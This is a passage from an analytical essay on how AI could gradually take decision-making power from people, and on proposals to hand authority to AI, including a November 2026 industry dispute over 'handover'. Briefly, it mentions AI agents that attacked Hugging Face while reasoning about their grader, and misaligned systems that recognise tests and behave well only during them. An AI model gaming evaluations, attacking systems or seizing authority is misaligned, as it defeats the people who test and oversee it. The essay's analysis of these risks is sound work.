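Most of this is argument and historical analogy, and the case is stronger for the economy and the state than for culture. Governments have clearly treated people differently when they needed them as workers or soldiers. The claim that harmful ideas used to die out reliably is harder to support, because human cultures produced many wars and persecutions without AI. How serious the process becomes also depends on how completely AI can replace people, since a country where AI did half of the work would still need its citizens for the rest.

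### Firms that remove people because people are slow

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay Ball adapted from a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, explains why businesses might feel they had no choice but to replace people. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and make its products, all better than rival companies where people work with AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happened throughout the world economy, competition would take control of commerce away from people, and markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

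Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow. The machines might value people highly and share the wealth with them. A few people might hold enormous power, or everyone might lose power. His title refers to an assumption he sees as widespread in the AI industry, that people will somehow stop directing world affairs.

A company's incentive to keep human reviewers depends on who pays for mistakes. In an invented example, having a person review a decision costs a company 2,000 dollars. The review has a 1% chance of catching an error that would cost the company 100,000 dollars, so it saves the company 1,000 dollars on average. The company will drop the review, and any competitor that keeps it will fall behind. But if the same error would also do 500,000 dollars of damage to people outside the company, the review is worth an average of 6,000 dollars to society. A law that made the company pay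 for all the damage would make the review profitable. Competition would then favour keeping the human reviewer, at least until an AI reviewer was just as good and cheaper.

Owners can stop making decisions and still keep the profits. Most shareholders today have never helped run the companies they own. But they rely on managers, auditors and courts to protect their interests, and in Ball's scenario AI systems might be doing those jobs too.

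Ball's remedies would concentrate power in a different way. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that he argued for not building the most dangerous kinds of system, for clearer limits on what AI systems may do, and perhaps for nationalising the industry and restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few. He hoped to achieve this mainly through incentives and agreements between government and industry. The magazine objects that this would give a few technology companies a government-backed monopoly. That seems a fair criticism of a plan to stop people losing influence, although Ball might reply that people can vote out a government that controls AI more easily than they can restrain a market that nobody controls.

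### Measuring the loss

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure that could help people track a gradual loss of influence. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, bases the measure on social choice theory, the field that produced Arrow's theorem. The measure uses the idea of a decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power.

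On a five-member council that decides by majority, any three members are just enough to carry a decision, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways AI can reduce people's power over decisions.

- Human disenfranchisement: automation leaves fewer people in the process. If the council shrank from five people to three because software did the rest of the work, two people would be enough to decide anything.
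- AI enfranchisement: AI systems become members of the groups that decide. If they took two of the five seats, only one of the ten minimal coalitions would consist entirely of people. The three remaining councillors could still pass a measure on their own, but only if they all agreed.
- AI agenda control: people cast all the votes, but an AI system chooses their options. If it reduced a thousand proposed projects to three, the councillors would be free to pick any of the three and would know nothing about the other 997.

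In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options that the system left out. It may also be hard to avoid, since no council could read a thousand proposals carefully and officials already draw up shortlists. To detect it, someone would have to compare the AI's shortlists with those that people would have made.

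The model also has a formal end point, at which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This definition doesn't mention AI, so three generals who ran a country together would meet it too. An observer would have to check who is in the coalition to tell whether people have lost power to machines or to other people. The measure is easier to apply to a council with written voting rules than to a market or a culture, where nobody has a list of who decides.

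Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler warning signs over time: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. None of these means much alone. The Polish clerks rarely disagreed with the algorithm, which could mean that its advice was good or that nobody was checking it. One way to find out would be to mix deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and count how many the clerks caught.

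Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to reverse the process because AI systems that had taken control would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to govern without them, and removing AI from thousands of institutions could be extremely expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations regularly test whether they could return decisions to people, and that policymakers consider a minimum number of people for groups that make high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, so pilots practise flying by hand. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decisions where people use it.

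### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing much human work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend on rents, which are income from owning something valuable, such as an oil field. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial precedent for states that would depend on income from AI.

Saudi Arabia became a unified kingdom in 1932 and found oil in large quantities in 1938. The king already held nearly all political power, and oil let his successors keep it without asking the population for much. Saudis pay no income tax on their wages, and the country has no elected national parliament. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the king announced about 130 billion dollars of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In 2020, after oil prices fell, the government tripled its sales tax to 15% and ended a monthly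 allowance for state employees. This is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts for people without the vote. They receive generous payments when their rulers are nervous but cannot protect those payments later.

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969. It had adopted a constitution in 1814, made its government answerable to parliament in 1884 and given women the vote in 1913, and it already had strong unions and a professional civil service. The public fund that parliament set up for the oil money in 1990 is now worth about 2 trillion dollars. Under a guideline parliament adopted in 2001, governments normally spend only the fund's expected annual return, which they currently put at 3%. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and they can vote out a government that misuses the fund.

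The contrast suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives strongly affect who controls it. If so, people who want a say over the wealth from AI should settle who owns it, who can inspect the accounts and who can dismiss the managers while governments still depend on the public. If they waited until the money arrived, they would have to negotiate with whoever already had it.

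Two countries aren't enough to establish this, and wider studies of oil and democracy disagree. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts and found little sign that oil makes them less democratic. Michael Ross, who has studied the question for decades, argues that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If Ross is right, it matters whether the rents go straight to the government, though Norway shows that a government can collect them and stay democratic.

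Norway is also an imperfect test of the effects of advanced AI, because its government never stopped needing its citizens. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and their taxes pay for much of the state. Even where oil revenue replaces taxes, a government still needs people to teach children and patrol borders, and AI might do that work too.

### Reasons to think people would keep their influence

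Laws and property rights often outlast the bargaining power that produced them. British aristocrats stopped supplying the king with knights centuries ago, and some of their families still own large parts of the countryside and of London. Most pensioners don't work or fight, yet receive a large share of public spending in many democracies. These examples are encouraging, but in each case other people uphold the arrangement. Pensioners have votes, and most younger people expect to be old one day. The aristocrats kept their land because courts and police protected it. Most of them lost their hereditary seats in parliament in 1999, when elected politicians no longer saw a reason for those seats. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, people's property would depend on whether those systems kept protecting it.

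Ball hopes that law can adapt. He wants rules that make any high-stakes action by an AI system traceable to a person, or to an organisation that people control, while leaving individuals free to use AI anonymously for most purposes. A court would then at least have somebody to hold responsible.

Automation may also be less inevitable than Ball's account of competition implies. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan argue that replacing people is only one way AI could develop, and that it has received too much attention because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They want researchers to build systems that make teams of people and AI more capable, and they think a growing number of businesses are becoming interested after disappointing attempts at full automation. If such teams outperform AI alone, companies that keep people would have a competitive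 advantage. That outcome is plausible with present systems. In chess, people working with computers could beat computers alone for some years, but the best programs now gain little from a human partner. A superintelligence would probably gain even less.

Slow adoption gives people more time to respond. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from a November survey by the US Census Bureau that, weighting firms by their number of employees, only 11% of Americans were using AI at work. The share of US firms that told the bureau they used AI later rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. The 11% and 22% figures count different things, so they don't show that use doubled, but most firms had still not adopted a technology that was already well known. Using AI for some task is also a long way from letting it run the company, though a firm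 that adopts AI late can still adopt it completely.

Voters could act before they lose influence, since they still have nearly all the power that the theory predicts they will lose. Surveys also show considerable opposition to letting AI decide matters such as parole. But no single delegation seems worth opposing, because it is sensible for a hospital to let AI schedule its operations or for a council to let AI draft its budget. Voters may also fear that a rival country that automates faster will become richer and better armed. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit such competition, as they did with nuclear weapons, but decisions handed over to AI are harder to count than missiles.

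### Sharing the wealth, and taking it back

If work stops giving people an income, they could receive a share of what AI earns. One proposal is a public wealth fund, which would own part of the AI industry on behalf of citizens. If the fund owned 20% of companies that together made $5 trillion in annual profit, it would receive up to $1 trillion a year, enough to pay 250 million adults $4,000 each. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a fund for the United States. Large companies would pay in 2.5% of their value each year in shares, and landowners would pay a similar tax on private land.

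Altman suggested another approach in 2024, universal basic compute. Everyone would receive a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. This could protect people better than a cash payment if AI companies needed citizens' computing power, because citizens could withhold it, much as workers can strike. They would have to organise, because a company could otherwise buy enough from those willing to sell.

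People who need money may also sell such shares for good. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a few people ended up with much of Russian industry. A law could ban permanent sales, but it would have to survive pressure from would-be buyers.

Alaska shows how a dividend can shrink even in a working democracy. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Its constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, leaving 1,022 dollars per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could at least vote on their next governor, and they elected a different one in 2018.

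People who had lost their political influence would have no such remedy. In explaining the Nobel Prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) writes that a ruling elite's promise of reforms that benefit everyone is often not credible, because the elite will have an incentive to break it later. A company that promised today to share future profits would have the same incentive, and so would a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

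Giving people ownership before they lose their bargaining power is therefore safer than promising them payments afterwards. A constitution could protect the dividend as well as the fund, and citizens could elect the fund's managers separately from the government. Dividing the shares between several funds in different countries would make it harder for any one government to cancel them all. But a share in an AI company or data centre is worth something only if the operators honour it, and operators who no longer feared a court, an election or a strike could stop paying.

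## Proposals to hand authority to AI, and the objections

One response to the danger of powerful people breaking their promises is a handover, which would deliberately put AI systems in charge so that no person was in a position to break those promises. By November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly arguing about whether any of them wanted a handover.

### A passage from 2024

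In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects people to keep earning a living for a while after AI overtakes them, because AI will still be expensive or inefficient at some tasks. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that people can no longer rely on this, and society will need a new way to organise the economy. One possibility he mentions is an economy of AI systems that give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that would ultimately derive from human values.

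Amodei suggested this very tentatively, alongside a large universal basic income, which he suspected would be only a small part of any solution, and "Whuffie points", a reputation currency from a science fiction novel. He also thought people might stay economically useful. He wrote that all of these ideas had "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation, and that he kept the discussion short because he lacked clear answers.

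The idea still raises a problem he did not discuss. Suppose the systems paid people twice as much for looking after an elderly parent as for writing poetry. Those rates could well reflect human values, since many people admire care more than poems. But a poet who disagreed would have nowhere else to go if every AI system used the same criteria, whereas today she can look for another publisher. The criteria would do much of what a national budget does now, and somebody would have to decide whose values to base them on.

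### Three jobs for an AI

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover, in which AI would hold power for people's benefit. The AI would have to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what was good for them. He distinguishes handover from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humanity as the ruler of the Earth, even by killing people or overriding their interests. He says successionism sums up what AI safety opposes. Alexander complains that some critics treat the two ideas as one, though he concedes that the essays he had in mind do distinguish them.

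His main argument is that the state is a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, a city would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently if robots could provide order and redistribution better. The comparison leaves out a legislature's power to decide what the services will be and who pays for them. Rubbish collectors work to a contract that somebody else wrote. A city can also dismiss them without their consent, but it might not be able to dismiss robots that make its laws.

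Alexander presents five proposals, from weakest to strongest. In the first three, AI serves as a soldier, a president and a member of parliament, respectively.

#### Soldiers

Alexander shares Dean Ball's worry that AI could replace the workers and soldiers whose refusal to cooperate would now stop a president from cancelling elections, and asks who should command an army of machines. A president who commanded it alone could stage a coup at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve every order, they could agree to share power. Requiring 51% of voters to approve each order using personal digital keys would prevent this, but he doubts that any country would adopt the rule. He would instead train the machines to be loyal to democracy itself, a design he calls "Kemalist AI".

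The name seems to refer to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's republic. That army also overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, so the model is worrying as well as encouraging.

Voters would still elect the government and decide its policies, but whoever trained the machines would decide what counts as democracy. Some cases are hard to judge. Britain, for example, held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament repeatedly extended its own term during the Second World War. Loyal machines would have to distinguish this from a president postponing an election to stay in office.

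Alexander admits that relying on such machines would be harder to reverse than relying on human soldiers. If a government could retrain them, it could train them to support a coup, and if it couldn't, nobody could correct any mistake in their definition of democracy. A country could allow retraining only after two parliamentary votes with an election in between, as Sweden requires for constitutional changes. It could also build machines that can refuse an order but never act on their own initiative. These could stop some coups without being able to install a government, though a mistaken refusal during an invasion might lose the war.

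#### A president

An army loyal to democracy would still take orders from whoever won the election, and Alexander imagines unscrupulous candidates winning with propaganda perfected by AI. He next proposes a constitutional amendment that lets an AI run for president. In his example, voters in 2028 choose between JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's model. He assumes that Claude 10 cannot lie, wants only to serve people, consults those who are wiser, and is closer to the voter's own opinions than the other candidates are. Alexander thinks bad politicians cause deaths and keep people poor, and he sees no reason to choose more of the same just because the better candidate is an AI.

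Voters would choose this president and could replace it at the next election, and Congress and the courts could continue as before. But Claude 10 would judge for itself when to follow public opinion and when to follow its conscience, so its objective would come largely from its training. Anthropic would presumably also want to correct faults in that objective. If the company could change the president's values between elections, it would hold much of the power of the office. If nobody could, a serious fault would go uncorrected until impeachment or the next election.

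The next vote would be a safeguard only if it was fair. Alexander worries about human candidates using propaganda, but it would be just as useful to an AI running for re-election, and the AI would probably be better at it. Voters would have to trust the AI's honesty when it had the most to gain from deceiving them. Alexander answers that Claude 10 has no desires of its own and therefore nothing to gain. This follows from how he describes it, but it is also the claim voters would most need to check.

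#### A delegate for every citizen

Elected representatives can be corrupt, and voters who decide directly may lack the time to study what they are voting on. Alexander illustrates the second problem with California, where special interests try to get voters to pass measures with misleading names. His joking example is an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, at the bottom of the text, hides 10 billion dollars for its sponsors.

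His third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", gives each citizen an AI delegate. People could train their delegates by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a pundit they like and listing their few disagreements. Each delegate would vote as its citizen would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. Citizens could override their delegate on any issue and vote themselves. The proposal resembles César Hidalgo's idea of citizens' bots. Lechterman worries that Hidalgo's version would favour people with more education and free time, and that worry applies here too.

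Negotiation can take account of how much people care, which a simple vote cannot. In an invented example, a clinic benefits Farah by 10 and harms George and Hana by 2 each, while a bus line benefits George by 10 and harms Farah and Hana by 2 each. Each project would lose a separate vote two to one, but both pass if Farah's and George's delegates agree to support both.

| Value of each project to its supporter | Farah | George | Hana | Total |
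|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8 | +8 | −4 | +12 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 |

When each project is worth only 3 to its supporter, Farah and George still gain by trading votes, but Farah, George and Hana together end up worse off. Hana's delegate would try to break the deal by offering Farah or George something better, and the other delegates would respond. Cleverer delegates would find more bargains that benefit the group as a whole, but also more that harm it. People would still have to write limits into the voting rule on what a majority could take from everyone else.

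Each citizen sets their own delegate's objective, although a company would probably build the delegate and decide how it turned questionnaire answers into votes. One person can withdraw easily, but abolishing the system would take a law, and the delegates would vote on that law unless enough citizens took back their votes. The Polish clerks hardly ever questioned their algorithm, which suggests that many citizens wouldn't bother.

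### Why the idea appeals

The 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that people will be drawn to ideologies that relieve the discomfort by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. A milder form of the same motive could also make handing authority to AI attractive. But the reasons an idea spreads don't show whether it is true, and the belief that people will always stay in charge is also comforting.

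The writer Ruxandra Teslo described a sense of inevitability among people who create AI. The blogger Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that she told The New York Times that some people in Silicon Valley would like an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. She also said that technology companies had always promised to increase what people could do, and that reducing human agency was now, for the first time, the stated goal. Many AI developers would dispute that last claim, and some denied it in November.

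### The dispute of November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke against handing control to AI in a New York Times interview on 18 November. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that doing so would be a "terrible idea", though they differed on the risks and safeguards. Altman thought control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he said companies would have to take account of competitive pressure, and that treating the next four years like the last four would be very bad.

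Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He also found it hard to imagine people controlling an AI that could keep improving itself without constraint, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026).

Neither man named Anthropic, but three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) linked their remarks to the company in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees had come to agree that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, as long as it is safe. She didn't say how many employees held this view. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI and that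 the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The article also described an old Anthropic slide that had come out in a lawsuit. The slide described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zvi found what seems to be the same slide in a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full corporate approval.

Mills quoted several of Amodei's remarks. In February 2026, Amodei said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give people orders. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills's summary was that Amodei had said AI should oversee research and potentially distribute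 economic resources. This is a stronger claim than Amodei made. He predicted that AI would lead research, and he included distributing resources as one item in a tentative list.

Ball, who had called the expectation that people will stop directing the world a "silent consensus", told Axios that it was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that only some of the people who held it thought that outcome would be good. An engineer who expects AI to take over decisions may dread it. Mills's account of the Anthropic employees doesn't separate the expectation from the wish, so a reader can't tell how many of them held both.

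#### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on X the same day. In the extract published in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he calls it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, societies should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

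He then distinguished governing from doing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. His view of automating tasks was mixed. According to Zvi's fuller copy of the post, he wanted possible limits on AI building its own successors, thought society might need to slow or stop some uses that threatened jobs, and warned that people may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment. He also accepted that people would simply want to keep doing some things themselves. He thought no single person or body should decide all these cases.

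Zvi finds the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that Amodei did not address the earlier remarks Mills had quoted. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a later Axios text reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that people familiar with the company's discussions still described the belief as common there. Amodei's denial and this account could both be true, since he spoke for himself and the sources described his staff.

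His distinction is clear for a self-driving car and for a president, but harder to apply to the cases in between. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, thinks the industry finds the two questions increasingly difficult to separate. A system that reads hospital scans does a task. One that decides which patients get the last intensive care beds also does a safety-critical task, but it needs a weight for each patient's life. If thousands of such systems ran a health service, they could set the health ministry's *w*, its weight on the poorest region, even though nobody had handed the government over to AI. The AI economy in Amodei's essay would count as governing under his distinction if its criteria applied to everyone.

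#### The charge against rivals

Amodei accused some other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that they repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without making their products any different. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei.

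The charge about automation seems fair, since OpenAI's agents already work for days without a person approving each step, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. But it also applies to Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version directly speeds up work on the next. Earlier in November, Anthropic had said it didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, but it hasn't explained at what point supervision stops being meaningful.

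The companies may differ more in what they want their models to refuse. In June, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quoted Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, who described a choice between a "loving ensouled machine God" from Anthropic and tools for humanity's own progress from OpenAI. He worried that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude might give the model authority to make complex ethical decisions, including who should be given power. This is a reasonable worry about a model that judges which orders are legitimate, but a model that never judged them would help anyone who controlled it, including a president planning a coup.

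All sides in this dispute had commercial interests at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their starting price on the day of Amodei's post. It earns money from automation, so it benefits from drawing the line in a place that makes automation acceptable. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, which many in the industry consider closest to superintelligence, and they benefit if customers think its leader would hand power to AI. Mills adds that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handover is feeding a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, not to robots. With customers, investors and politicians listening, any chief executive would deny wanting a handover, so the denials are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

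The three leaders said similar things about who should be in charge. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), they disagreed about whether people could give up that authority or would find it impossible to use.

### Advice without authority

AI could also help citizens govern while leaving every decision to them. The essay in which Amodei imagined AI systems handing out resources gives more space to this idea. He suggests using AI to collect opinions, look for compromises and find common ground, as the Habermas Machine tried to do. He would let it help judges apply vague legal standards more evenly, but not replace the judges. He also imagines an AI that gets each person everything the government legally owes them, which would have helped the Australians who had to find old payslips to disprove a Robodebt bill. He admits these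 ideas are vague and may be unrealistically utopian.

The health ministry could use such help to choose between programmes A and B. An AI system would estimate the effects of each and show citizens what different values of *w* would mean for them and for others. Each citizen would then choose a value, and the ministry would use the middle one. If seven citizens chose 1, 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.6, 2 and 3, *w* would be 1.5 and the ministry would fund B. As in the earlier vote on a tax rate, nobody could gain by exaggerating. But a whole budget contains thousands of such numbers, and people would soon want someone to choose the rest for them.

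An AI delegate still votes when the citizen it represents ignores it, while an AI adviser does not. If citizens are busy, AI systems could end up passing most of a country's laws. A parliament could limit this by making each delegation expire after a year unless the citizen renewed it.

Even an AI that only advised could influence decisions by leaving things out. Citizens could compare advisers from different companies, but that would help less if all of them had learned from the same material. Newspapers and party leaflets also leave things out, though few readers rely on one of them for everything.

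### Finding out whether an AI is aligned

In his thought experiment, Alexander assumes that Claude 10 is a good candidate. He expects readers to object that it will turn out to be evil, and asks whether they must be so cynical. It is fair to ask readers to accept the assumption, but real voters would have only tests and a track record to judge by.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 AI systems are being considered for government and 10 of them would abuse the position. If the tests pass every good system and catch nine of the bad ones, one of the 91 that pass is bad, or about 1%. If the bad systems can recognise a test and behave well during it, the tests might catch only two. Then eight of the 98 that pass are bad, or about 8%. Human candidates might give voters worse odds, but a bad human president eventually dies, has to sleep and can't be in every office at once.

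Some evidence suggests present tests are closer to the second case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days reasoning about how a grader would judge them. Developers rely partly on reading models' written reasoning, but Brockman warned in November that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and others there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

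### Keeping power in human hands

Opponents of handover also face a problem, because an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever it obeyed. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, including military superiority, and use it to spread democracy. His plan addresses the danger of foreign dictators, but it doesn't explain what would stop the president of one of those democracies from using the same AI at home, the problem that led Alexander to his loyal machines.

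Boaz Barak, an AI researcher who wants people to keep control, suggests that developers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, keep the aligned ones ahead, and prevent the rest from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Zvi praises this proposal but notes that it needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed handover. Zvi thinks most AI leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted and not a good solution, but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers less doomed is not to build superintelligence at all. That would avoid the problem only if every country capable of building it agreed and could check on the others.

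Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report how much of their AI development work they have automated. Governments could act on this proposal sooner, and the reports would at least show whether a handover was already happening inside the companies.

The two sides partly disagree about timing, because people who keep power now could still hand it over later, while a handover might be permanent. To continue with invented figures, suppose an aligned AI would do 10 units more good each year than human governments, and a bad one in permanent control would do 5,000 units of harm. If the chance of a bad system is now 8%, handing over immediately has an expected loss of 400 units. Waiting ten years for tests that cut the chance to 1% would forgo 100 units of benefit and leave an expected loss of 50, for a total of 150.

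But people could also lose power for good while they waited. If there were a 6% chance during those ten years that a small group would use obedient AI to seize permanent control, and this was just as bad, the loss from waiting would rise by 300 to 450. Handing over now would then be slightly better. If the chance were 4% instead, waiting would be better again. Opponents of handover therefore have a strong interest in laws and military rules that make such a seizure harder. So do its supporters, as long as nobody can tell which systems are aligned.
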